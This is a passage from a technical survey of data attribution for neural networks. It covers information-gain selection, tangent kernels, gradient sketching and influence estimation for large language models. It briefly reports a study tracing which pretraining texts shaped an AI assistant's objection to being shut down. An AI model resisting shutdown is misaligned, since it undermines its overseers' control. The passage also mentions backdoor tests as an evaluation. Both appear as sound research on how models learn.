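At very high noise, information gain is almost additive, so $\alpha$ approaches 0, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the guarantee approaches 100%. But when a score is additive, sorting the examples by their individual scores gives the same answer as a greedy search. The guarantee is therefore strongest where greedy search has the least advantage over sorting. It is weakest at low noise, where interactions between examples matter most.

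The refined formula also applies to information loss in some cases. When gain has diminishing returns, loss has increasing returns and a curvature of 0, so the guarantee reduces to $\gamma$, calculated for loss. In the two-example model, the two separate losses add to 74% of the joint loss at a noise variance of 1, but only 26% at 0.01. Copies therefore weaken the guarantee for loss, and the guarantee disappears as the noise approaches zero.

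#### Greedy selection in practice

Greedy searches often do much better than these bounds. Das and Kempe compared greedy regression with exhaustive search on three small problems, selecting two to eight variables each time. Two problems used real data, to predict Boston house prices from 15 features and life expectancy in 65 countries from 29 indicators, and the third used synthetic data. The greedy selections were optimal or nearly so in all three, even though some of the real variables were highly correlated. On the real data, the submodularity ratio was below 0.4 in most cases, which guarantees only about a third of the best $R^2$. When they ignored sets that could add little to the selection, the ratio rose to 0.8 or more.

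Bian and colleagues report similar results for the reduction in the total variance of a linear model's parameters, a Bayesian criterion closer to information gain. This criterion isn't submodular either. On 14 houses from the Boston data, the greedy selections were close to the best ones found by exhaustive search, and the submodularity ratio was close to 1 along the greedy path.

Das and Kempe also analyse a simpler procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the variable with the largest covariance with the part of the target still unexplained. For large datasets, Tailor and colleagues approximate information gain by dropping the denominator from the greedy rule, which is the same as orthogonal matching pursuit when all features have the same length. The guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit is weaker than the one for greedy regression, because the exponent is $\gamma$ multiplied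 by an eigenvalue that is at most 1. In the three experiments, it did only slightly worse than greedy regression.

These results make greedy information gain a reasonable heuristic, but the comparisons with exhaustive search involved no more than 30 candidates. An attribution method may have to choose hundreds of examples from thousands, which makes exhaustive search impossible. Tailor and colleagues do not report the submodularity ratio for their networks, so it is unclear how close their greedy subsets are to the best ones.

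## Computing the scores for a neural network

Information loss and information gain both need a variance for the prediction, but a trained network gives one fixed output for each input. The entropy of a Gaussian falls without limit as its variance approaches zero, so a fixed output has an entropy of minus infinity, with or without $S$ in the training data. The difference between these two entropies is undefined. Tailor and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Gaussian process surrogate, whose kernel they build from the network's gradients.

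### The kernel of a trained network

Close to the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the output changes almost in proportion to the change in the parameters:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + \nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

Here $\nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ is a row of $P$ derivatives, one for each parameter. These are the tangent features of $x$. Now treat each parameter's deviation from $\hat\theta$ as an independent Gaussian quantity with variance 1. The outputs at two inputs then have covariance

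$$k(x, x') = \nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x)\, \nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x')^\top.$$

Two inputs have a large kernel value if the same small changes to the parameters would strongly affect both outputs. With this kernel, the variance formulas for Gaussian process regression apply directly. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning call the same construction the linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained parameters.

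A network with two parameters shows how the kernel depends on training. Let $f(x) = a \max(0, bx)$, and suppose training ends at $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. For positive inputs, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $x$ and $2x$, so $k(x, x') = 5xx'$. If training started at $a = b = 1$, the kernel was initially $2xx'$.

The kernel also depends on how the network is parameterized. Replacing $b$ with $b'/10$ and setting $b' = 10$ leaves every prediction unchanged, but the derivative with respect to $b'$ is ten times smaller and the kernel becomes $1.04xx'$. Tailor and colleagues similarly rescale each layer's gradients according to its width for their image classifiers before the removal and backdoor tests, but not for the language model BERT or in their experiment on selecting small training sets. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant wouldn't matter, because one could multiply $\sigma^2$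 by the same constant to compensate. But a factor that differs between layers can change which examples look similar, and Tailor and colleagues don't report how sensitive the rankings are to it.

For classification, the surrogate's targets are one-hot codes (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) with the mean subtracted. These targets do not affect the variance, but the choice of which output to differentiate does. Tailor and colleagues differentiate the logit for the query's correct class in the removal and backdoor tests. When they select a small training set for many queries at once, they use the single output defined in TRAK, which reduces the multiclass problem to one logistic regression.

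#### The infinite-width kernel

The kernel above is an empirical neural tangent kernel. Without "empirical", the name usually refers to the theoretical kernel of an infinitely wide network at its random starting parameters. Under suitable scaling, that kernel doesn't change during training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) compares it to a frozen set of interactions between inputs. The kernel depends on the architecture, but not on anything the network has learned.

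The studies discussed so far use three different versions:

| Study | Network | Where the gradients come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Infinitely wide | Random starting parameters |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Actual size | Starting parameters, random or pretrained |
| Tailor and colleagues | Actual size | Trained parameters |

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) arrives at the third version differently. It starts from influence functions for a network that predicts a material's critical temperature from 120 numbers, then linearises the network at its trained parameters. The resulting kernel determines the regularised influence of one material on another.

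### Selecting examples for one query

Storing full gradients is usually impossible. For a network with five million parameters, the gradients of 50,000 images would fill a terabyte at four bytes per number. Tailor and colleagues therefore compress each gradient into a sketch of $K$ numbers:

$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\, \mathbf{B}\, \nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x)^\top.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ has $K$ rows and $P$ columns of random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the same $\mathbf{B}$ is used for every example. $K$ is 4096 for the image classifiers and 20,480 for BERT, where only gradients from the linear layers are included. Harutyunyan and colleagues used a cruder method, keeping the gradients of 2,000 randomly chosen weights in each layer.

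The inner product $\phi_x^\top \phi_{x'}$ equals $k(x, x')$ on average over random choices of $\mathbf{B}$. For two gradients at right angles, the error in the estimated cosine has a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.016 at $K = 4096$. This is small for one pair, but among 50,000 images unrelated to the query, about one will have an estimated cosine beyond $\pm 0.067$ by chance, so weak similarities can be hard to distinguish from noise.

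The selection by approximate information gain then runs as follows:

1. Compute and sketch the gradient of the chosen output for every training example and for the query.
2. Start with an empty subset $A$, the precision matrix $\mathbf{Q}_A = \mathbf{I}$ and the search vector $\mathbf{r}_A = \phi_*$, where $\phi_*$ is the query's sketch.
3. Find the unused example with the largest value of $(\phi_x^\top \mathbf{r}_A)^2$ and add it to $A$.
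4. Update the inverse of $\mathbf{Q}_A$, recompute $\mathbf{r}_A = \mathbf{Q}_A^{-1} \phi_*$, and return to step 3 until $A$ has $M$ examples.

The precision matrix is $K \times K$ and accumulates what the chosen examples reveal:

$$\mathbf{Q}_A = \mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{x \in A} \phi_x \phi_x^\top.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{Q}_A^{-1}$ provides all the quantities in the greedy rule. The variance of the latent prediction is $v(A) = \phi_*^\top \mathbf{Q}_A^{-1} \phi_*$, a candidate's variance is $v_A(x) = \phi_x^\top \mathbf{Q}_A^{-1} \phi_x$, and its covariance with the prediction is $c_A(x) = \phi_x^\top \mathbf{Q}_A^{-1} \phi_* = \phi_x^\top \mathbf{r}_A$.

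Adding an example changes $\mathbf{Q}_A$ by a single outer product. The Sherman–Morrison formula turns this into a cheap update of the inverse, without a new inversion:

$$\mathbf{Q}_{A \cup \{x\}}^{-1} = \mathbf{Q}_A^{-1} - \frac{\mathbf{Q}_A^{-1} \phi_x \phi_x^\top \mathbf{Q}_A^{-1}}{\sigma^2 + v_A(x)}.$$

Tailor and colleagues call $\mathbf{r}_A$ a residual query because it is the query's sketch minus the part that the chosen examples explain. Suppose $K = 2$, the query's sketch is $(0.8, 0.6)$, two identical training examples have the sketch $(1, 0)$, and a third has $(0, 1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the two copies score 0.64 each in the first search and the third example scores 0.36, so the search returns one of the copies. The residual query is then $(0.16, 0.6)$. In the second search, the remaining copy scores 0.026 and the third example still scores 0.36, so the search returns the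 third example. These two selections reduce the variance from 1 to 0.488 and then to 0.2. With $\sigma^2 = 100$, the residual query after the first selection is about $(0.79, 0.6)$, and the second search returns the other copy.

### The linear-response correction

Step 3 isn't quite the greedy rule for information gain, which divides the squared covariance by $\sigma^2 + v_A(x)$. The approximation that removes this denominator uses the same device as an influence function. Give the candidate a weight $\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ leaves it out and $\varepsilon = 1$ includes it fully. The variance of the latent prediction becomes

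$$v(\varepsilon) = v(A) - \frac{\varepsilon\, c_A(x)^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon\, v_A(x)}.$$

Its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $-c_A(x)^2 / \sigma^2$. A straight-line step to $\varepsilon = 1$ then gives

$$v(A \cup \{x\}) \approx v(A) - \frac{c_A(x)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is the same for every candidate, the largest estimated reduction belongs to the candidate with the largest $(\phi_x^\top \mathbf{r}_A)^2$.

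The estimate always overstates the reduction in variance. Dividing the estimated reduction by the true one gives $1 + v_A(x)/\sigma^2$, so the relative error is the candidate's variance divided by the observation noise:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{v_A(x)}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the first pick has variance 1, so the relative error is 4. The formula predicts a reduction of 2.56, but the true reduction is 0.512 and there is only a variance of 1 to remove. The approximation is useless as an estimate of variance at low noise, though it may still rank candidates correctly. It affects only which example is chosen, and the update of $\mathbf{Q}_A$ afterwards is exact, so the error does not build up in the variance across steps.

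The approximate ranking goes wrong when candidates have very different variances. If an example with the sketch $(0, 10)$ is added to the same pool, its covariance with the prediction is 6, so the approximate rule scores it 36, against 0.64 for each copy. The exact rule scores it $36/100.25 = 0.36$, against $0.64/1.25 = 0.51$ for a copy, and therefore selects a copy. Examples with long gradients have an unfair advantage under the approximation unless the noise is large compared with their variance.

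The same shortcut would work for information loss, although Tailor and colleagues do not propose it. Removing an example from the retained data $R$ raises the variance by $c_R(x)^2/(\sigma^2 - v_R(x))$. The straight-line estimate of this increase is $c_R(x)^2/\sigma^2$, which is too low by the fraction $v_R(x)/\sigma^2$. This fraction is the example's leverage and is always less than 1. Most leverages are small in a large dataset, so the shortcut could be more accurate for loss than for gain.

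### Searching a vector database

A vector database stores vectors and returns those with the largest inner product with a search vector. Its index lets it skip most entries, at the risk of missing a few good matches. The covariance $\phi_x^\top \mathbf{r}_A$ is the inner product of a fixed stored sketch $\phi_x$ with one search vector $\mathbf{r}_A$, so the database can search by covariance. The denominator $v_A(x)$ doesn't suit this kind of search because it is a separate quadratic expression for each candidate and changes after every pick.

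Squaring makes a large negative inner product count as much as a large positive one. To find both, Tailor and colleagues suggest searching once with $\mathbf{r}_A$ and once with $-\mathbf{r}_A$, then merging the results. Some indexes in the open-source library FAISS can also rank by absolute inner product.

The table gives the main computational requirements, with figures for choosing 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at $K = 4096$. The operation counts ignore constant factors.

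| Part of the calculation | Cost | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the gradients | One pass over the data | Similar to one training epoch |
| Storing the sketches in 32-bit numbers | $O(NK)$ | 0.8 GB |
| Updating the precision matrix | $O(MK^2)$ | 0.8 billion operations |
| Searching without an index | $O(MNK)$ | 10 billion operations |

The storage figure is for a single output. If the features are gradients of the query's class logit, each class needs its own set of sketches, so covering all ten classes takes 8.2 GB and ten sets of gradients.

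The search takes more computation than the updates, so an index could save a lot of time. Without an index, the approximation saves little, because a program can store every candidate's variance and correct it after each pick with a second scan of the sketches. The exact greedy rule then takes only about twice as much computation as the approximate one. The main reason to accept the approximation is therefore that it allows the use of a vector database. Tailor and colleagues treat compatibility with vector search as a design constraint, but they did not build the database and describe a full implementation as beyond their scope. They report no search times and no count of the examples that an approximate index would miss.

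Sketches also reduce the computation needed for information loss. Its precision matrix initially includes the whole training set, which takes about $NK^2$ operations, or 840 billion for CIFAR-10. However, all queries that use the same output can share this matrix, and each later removal is another rank-one update, so the work of conditioning on nearly all the data is done only once per output.

### How well the approximations track information loss

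In the two-class CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, exact information gain recovered close to 100% of the information loss once $\sigma^2$ reached 10,000. Tailor and colleagues also compared approximate and exact gain with $\sigma^2$ fixed at 1,000, and the two curves almost coincided.

This setting favours the correction because, at $\sigma^2 = 1000$, a candidate needs a variance of 100 before the relative error reaches 10%. The experiment confirms the algebra at high noise but does not test the approximate rule at low noise, although the tuning grid for the main experiments extends down to $10^{-6}$. The exact gain scores nearly 100% against a greedy search inside the same surrogate, which shows that the two calculations agree but does not test whether they match retrained networks.

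### Sketching and matrix inversion

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Tailor and colleagues also cite. It guarantees that a projection to a modest number of dimensions approximately preserves the distances between a fixed set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that this guarantee isn't enough for a score that inverts a matrix, because the projection also changes the matrix.

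An artificial case shows how far the variance calculated from the sketches can be from the variance calculated from the full gradients. Suppose 50,000 training gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to the query's gradient, which also has length 1. The training data then carry no information about the query, and the variance of the latent prediction stays at 1. After projection to 4,096 dimensions, each inner product is still close to zero, with a typical error of 0.016. But 50,000 vectors cannot all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, and together they cover every direction, including the query's. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance calculated from the sketches is about 0.08 instead of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 10{,}000$, it is 0.999.

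Hu and colleagues explain why the noise level makes such a difference. They study influence functions with a damping term, but the covariance in the surrogate has the same algebraic form:

$$c_D(x) = \sigma^2\, \nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x)\, (\mathbf{G} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla f_{\hat\theta}(x_*)^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is the sum of the outer products of the training gradients. The observation noise takes the place of the damping. Without damping, they prove that a sketch must have at least as many dimensions as the training gradients span, which in a large network is roughly the number of training examples. With damping, the required $K$ is proportional to the effective dimension,

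$$d = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \sigma^2},$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix $\mathbf{K}_D$. A direction counts almost fully if its eigenvalue is far above $\sigma^2$ and hardly at all if it is far below. In the surrogate, $d$ is also the sum of the training examples' leverages. In the artificial case it is 25,000 at $\sigma^2 = 1$, far more than 4,096, and only 5 at $\sigma^2 = 10{,}000$.

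Real gradients are much less spread out. Hu and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for three models trained on 5,000 images each, including a ResNet-9 on two CIFAR-10 classes. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so at moderate damping the effective dimension was far below 5,000. The error began to shrink once the sketch size was comparable to the effective dimension, and they found that a sketch 10 to 100 times that size was enough in practice. By that rule, $K = 4096$ is adequate for effective dimensions up to a limit between about 40 and 400. Tailor and colleagues do not report the effective dimension of their networks, so we can't tell whether their sketches are large enough by this rule.

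The guarantee also has a gap for new queries, because part of a query's gradient may lie outside the span of the training gradients. In an exact calculation, that part has no effect on the query's covariance with a training example. Sketching mixes it with the part inside the span, which causes an error that Hu and colleagues call leakage. Their bound on leakage again requires a sketch that grows with the full span, although in their experiments leakage shrank quickly as $K$ increased.

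The problem is milder for information gain because its matrix covers only the chosen examples, so the effective dimension is at most $M$. Information loss uses the full training set, so the problem is worse, especially at low noise.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, heavier damping reduced the sketching error, but the linear datamodelling score usually peaked at an intermediate level of damping. Raising the noise until the sketch is accurate would therefore not be a good solution. They recommend choosing the damping first, with a large sketch, and then finding the smallest sketch that preserves the scores. Tailor and colleagues instead fix $K$ and then tune $\sigma^2$, so the tuned noise may partly compensate for errors in the sketch.

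### The linearised network and the real one

Even an exact calculation describes the linearised network, and retraining the real network may have a different effect. The most direct evidence is the comparison by Harutyunyan and colleagues described earlier, in which linearisation worked well for pretrained networks but failed for a small convolutional network trained from scratch. They also tried strongly penalising changes to the weights from their starting values, which should make a linear approximation more accurate. This raised the correlation from 0.877 to 0.931 for a pretrained ResNet-18, but lowered it from 0.895 to 0.519 for a pretrained ResNet-50. The network trained from scratch reached only 0.07.

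This is a reason for caution about the results of Tailor and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT from pretrained weights but trained their image classifiers from scratch. It isn't conclusive, because the two groups linearise at different points. A linearisation at the starting weights has to remain accurate throughout training, whereas one at the trained weights has to remain accurate only as far as the solution without $S$. The approximation at the trained weights can be good if retraining ends nearby, but the method doesn't guarantee that the same features still apply if it ends far away.

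Later studies confirm that the weights of practical-sized networks change too much during training for a kernel fixed at the start to remain accurate. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, measured how much the gradients change near the starting parameters. A network with one hidden layer failed a theoretical stability condition even at a width of ten million. A WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, missed it by many orders of magnitude, and more training data widened the gap. When they trained WideResNets on a series of tasks, the weights kept changing substantially even at widths beyond those used in practice.

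Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with regression using the corresponding infinite-width kernels. Adding a layer changed the networks' errors differently from the regression errors. A kernel that ignores training gave almost the same errors as the tangent kernel, which suggests that the tangent kernel captures little of the effect of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also describes linearised networks as unrealistic in several critical ways. These results support taking the gradients at the trained parameters, but they do not show that doing so is accurate enough.

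One experiment by Wenger and colleagues tests a variance computed from the kernel at trained parameters. It uses a contextual bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. A common strategy adds a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation to the predicted reward, so that the program also tries actions whose rewards are uncertain. Setting this multiple by infinite-width theory often did no better than choosing actions at random. Fitting the scale of the variance to the data, by maximising the probability that the Bayesian model assigned to them, came close to the best result.

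The variance can therefore be used once it is scaled correctly, which fits with the need to tune $\sigma^2$. But the best constant multiple was 0.01, the smallest of the four tested, so the program may have done well mainly by ignoring the variance. The experiment is weak evidence that the variance measures a network's uncertainty.

Tailor and colleagues do not compare their surrogate's variance with the spread of predictions across retrained networks. That comparison would require many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues could predict the effect of removing a single example on the average output, but they needed a very large number of runs to see it clearly. For variance, an information loss of 0.1 nats corresponds to a 22% increase. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, it takes about 400 runs with the subset and 400 without it for an increase of that size to be two standard errors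 above zero.

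## Estimating the scores for large language models

The experiments by Tailor and colleagues include only one language task, in which they fine-tune BERT, a text encoder from 2018, on RTE, a small dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, so it chooses between two answers and generates no text. No later work appears to apply information loss or information gain to a model that generates text.

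The definitions do not rule out estimating the scores for large language models. The practical obstacles are choosing an output to explain, handling a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, accounting for training in several stages, and checking the results without retraining.

### Choosing an output for text

At each position in a text, a language model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The surrogate needs a single number to differentiate, which could be a token's logit, a function of its probability, or the probability of a whole response.

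Information loss concerns uncertainty about the next-token probabilities themselves, not the entropy of the next-token distribution. For example, if a prompt asks for the result of a fair coin toss, a good model splits the probability evenly between heads and tails however much data it has seen, so the entropy stays high.

A raw logit is a poor choice for two reasons. First, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of a logit's variance has no effect on the text. Second, class logits require storing a separate set of sketches for each class, and a language model's vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more, compared with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

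The log-odds of the actual next token, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, avoid both problems. TRAK uses this output, and so do Tailor and colleagues when they select small training sets. One set of sketches then serves every query. However, the labels now affect the features directly, because in text the label is the next token. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" have the same context before the last word, but the surrogate differentiates the log-odds of "Paris" in the first and of "Rome" in the second. Information loss could therefore give different credit to a correct and an incorrect label at the same input.

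The log-probability $\ln p$, which is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, gives different features again. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* derives the relation

$$\nabla \ln p = (1-p)\, \nabla \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the gradient of the log-probability is 100 times shorter than that of the log-odds. In the surrogate, shortening a training token's features by a factor of 100 has the same effect as multiplying its noise variance by 10,000. With the log-probability, a token that states a well-learned fact therefore seems to carry almost no information. For a one-token query, rescaling the query's features has no effect because the factor cancels in the ratio of variances, so the choice between log-probability and log-odds matters only for the training tokens' features.

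To test the choice, the same study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the documents stating each fact were its only possible source. In one setting, 50 documents stated each fact and an equal number of distractors imitated the wording of the queries. Ranking documents by the dot product of loss gradients recovered 1% of the correct documents. Replacing the loss with log-odds raised this to 35%. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it from 1% to 30%, because the evidence for a fact is in a few tokens and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The two changes together raised it to 100%.

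Changing the output to log-odds also helped in a removal test on a separate fact-tracing benchmark. Retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy on the facts by 40% when TRAK used log-odds gradients, compared with 8% for standard TRAK. For EK-FAC influence, log-odds and token selection together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Token selection made little difference on this benchmark.

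A Bayesian classifier would still discount confident tokens somewhat. In logistic regression, an example adds to the precision in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Squared loss gradients imply a much larger discount of $(1-p)^2$, or 0.0001, while log-odds features with constant noise apply none. The retrieval results support using no discount, but they come from influence methods, and it is unclear whether information loss would behave the same way.

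Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that loss gradients worked best and that TRAK's output function did badly. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because their version of TRAK applied its correction once per example rather than once per token.

#### Whole responses

For a response of several tokens, the simplest output is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A sum can hide uncertainty, though. If two tokens' values are equally uncertain but always move in opposite directions, their sum has no variance at all. An alternative is the joint entropy of all $T$ token outputs, which gives an information loss of

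$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\det \mathbf{V}(D \setminus S)}{\det \mathbf{V}(D)},$$

where $\mathbf{V}$ is the $T \times T$ covariance matrix of the outputs. This counts uncertainty about every token, including those that affect only the phrasing. A user who wants to know where a date in the answer came from would do better to score the tokens of the date alone.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) attributes a whole response by training one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then ranking training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. The method needs no inverse Hessian, but it measures how the loss changes after gradient steps rather than a change in uncertainty.

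### Storage and conditioning at corpus scale

Tailor and colleagues use sketches of 20,480 numbers for BERT. At two bytes per number, sketches for a billion documents would need about 41 TB. Chang and colleagues have built a larger index, with 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million documents. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) put its size at 87 TB in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

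These figures assume one sketch per document, but the surrogate treats each token as a separate observation. Summing a document's token gradients to save space can lose information, because two tokens with equal and opposite features would each reduce the variance but sum to zero. At about 440 tokens per document, the average in Chang and colleagues' corpus, separate sketches for every token of a billion documents would take 18,000 TB.

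Information loss also requires conditioning on nearly the whole dataset, but this takes relatively little computation once the sketches exist. The precision matrix has 20,480 rows and columns and fits in 1.7 GB. Building it from a billion sketches takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ multiplications, or a little over an hour on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ per second. Computing the gradients, which information gain requires too, takes far longer. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over 160 billion tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model would take the same processor about 890 days.

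The more serious problem with information loss at this scale is that sketching limits how irreplaceable the documents can be. The documents' leverages add up to at most the number of dimensions in the sketch, which is 20,480, so the average leverage across a billion documents is at most about 0.00002. By the single-example formula, a document with average leverage has an information loss of no more than about 0.00001 nats for any query. A document with unusual content can score much higher, but the surrogate can treat at most about 20,000 documents as nearly irreplaceable. Full gradients have no such limit when a model has more parameters than the corpus has documents.

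Part of this redundancy is real, of course, because thousands of pages may repeat the same fact. Information gain can still find those pages.

### Training in stages

Gaussian process regression uses one dataset, and the order of the data doesn't affect the result. A document from the first day of training gets the same credit as one from the last day if their features are the same. Developers usually pretrain a language model with only one or a few passes over the corpus, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and often then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to withhold.

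The final parameters therefore do not minimize a single training loss, as the influence function assumes they do. The variance formulas can be calculated at any parameters, but the argument for treating the result as an approximate posterior still requires the parameters to be near a minimum.

Researchers have mostly dealt with this by studying one stage at a time. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, calculated influence on pretrained models even when the response they wanted to explain came from a fine-tuned assistant. They acknowledge that their method doesn't handle pretraining and fine-tuning together. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC influence to models trained in several stages.

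### Checking the results without retraining

Retraining an eight-billion-parameter model without each set of documents would have taken too much compute, so Chang and colleagues used a test they call tail-patching. Starting from the final model, they train for one step on a retrieved document and record the change in the probability of the correct answer. They average this change over the top ten documents for each query.

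This test measures the effect of training on a document one more time, not the effect of never having trained on it, so it may favour methods that estimate the effect of a single training step. It also measures a shift in probability, so a document that only makes a prediction more certain would score zero.

Testing information loss directly would be far harder. Detecting a change of 0.00001 nats in the spread of predictions between retrained models would take about 40 billion training runs with the document and as many without it. Only removing a large group of documents could have a measurable effect.

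Even influence functions may not reliably predict the effects of real changes to the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering that data.

### Influence at the scale of pretraining

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to very large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. They used EK-FAC and reused each training gradient for dozens of queries. They also tried a keyword filter to shorten the list of candidates.

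Their results suggest that larger models generalise more abstractly. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short strings of words with the conversation and little else. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was spread over many passages, so a short list would leave out much of the total. Influence also fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

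The calculation covered only some layers and a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so it probably missed more influential passages. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the effect of re-optimising the model close to its trained parameters, but did not test how well that effect matches that of retraining.

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduced the compute and memory needed to compress the gradients of large models. At each token, the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product of two much shorter vectors. LoGra projects these two vectors separately instead of the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing each vector to 64 numbers compresses the gradient to 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices have about 500,000 entries in total, whereas a single matrix projecting the full gradient to the same size would have 69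 billion.

#### A full pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues use an equivalent projection in TrackStar, which they applied to an entire pretraining corpus. Their model has eight billion parameters and trained twice on 160 billion tokens of web text. TrackStar calculates its score in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and divide each entry by its typical size during training.
2. Project the result to 65,536 dimensions.
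3. Multiply it by $\mathbf{R}^{-1/2}$, where $\mathbf{R}$ is the sum of the outer products of the projected training gradients.
4. Scale it to unit length, and take the dot product with the query's vector.

This is close to a quantity that appears in information loss. The surrogate's precision matrix is the identity matrix plus $1/\sigma^2$ times a sum of the same kind as $\mathbf{R}$. When the second term dominates, steps 3 and 4 give the correlation $\rho$ between the latent values of a training example and the query, up to the signs of the residuals. Because information loss depends only on $\rho^2$ and the example's leverage, an index like TrackStar's could also store leverages and rank documents by an approximate information loss.

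However, TrackStar sums loss gradients over all the tokens in a document, so tokens the model predicts confidently have little weight. Chang and colleagues also found that documents resembling the questions' template dominated the results. To suppress these, they replaced most of $\mathbf{R}$ with a matrix calculated from the evaluation queries, giving that matrix 99% of the weight for the web corpus.

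In a test on 5,415 facts, TrackStar was best at finding documents that raised the probability of the correct answer in the tail-patch test, but BM25 keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. In larger models, the influential documents were more likely to state the fact. Many influential documents gave only indirect support, for example by mentioning a common name or the same kind of relation.

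Chang and colleagues measured retrieval by averaging, over queries, one divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence, so a perfect method would score 1. TRAK scored 0.401 with only 300 distractors per query, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset. Success on a dataset the size of RTE is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a pretraining corpus.

| Work | Largest model | Text scored | Main cost | Check on accuracy |
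|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | Part of a pretraining corpus | Gradients recomputed for each batch of queries | Re-optimising near the trained parameters |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million documents | 87 TB index | One further training step |
| *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* | 4 billion, fine-tuned | Thousands of invented documents | 2,400 GPU-hours for the main tests | Known sources, with retraining on a second benchmark |
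| Kreer and colleagues | 2.8 billion | 400 passages | 2,000 passes over the passages | Retraining, but only for a model with 14 million parameters |

OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match parts of a model's output word for word. A match shows that the text was available during training but doesn't show that it affected the output. The search would also miss a passage that influenced the output but was worded differently.

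Open-source software has made the gradient-based calculations easier to run. The libraries *dattri-LLM* (2026) and Bergson (2026) support data attribution for language models.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues estimate influence without a Hessian. They replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over networks with similar parameters:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left( -\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2 \right).$$

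The first term favours parameters with a low training loss, and the second keeps them close to the trained values $\hat\theta$. Now give the loss of training example $i$ a weight $\beta_i$ and let $\phi(\theta)$ be any behaviour of the model. Differentiating the average of $\phi$ with respect to the weight gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial \beta_i} = \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi).$$

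This negative covariance is the Bayesian influence function. If $\phi$ is the loss at the query, a training example is helpful when small parameter changes tend to raise or lower its loss and the query loss together.

Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by sampling parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows a gradient from a small batch of training data, pulls the parameters back towards $\hat\theta$ and adds random noise. After each step, they record the losses on the candidate passages and queries. This doesn't require gradients for individual passages, and the loss of every token can be recorded separately.

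#### The connection with information loss

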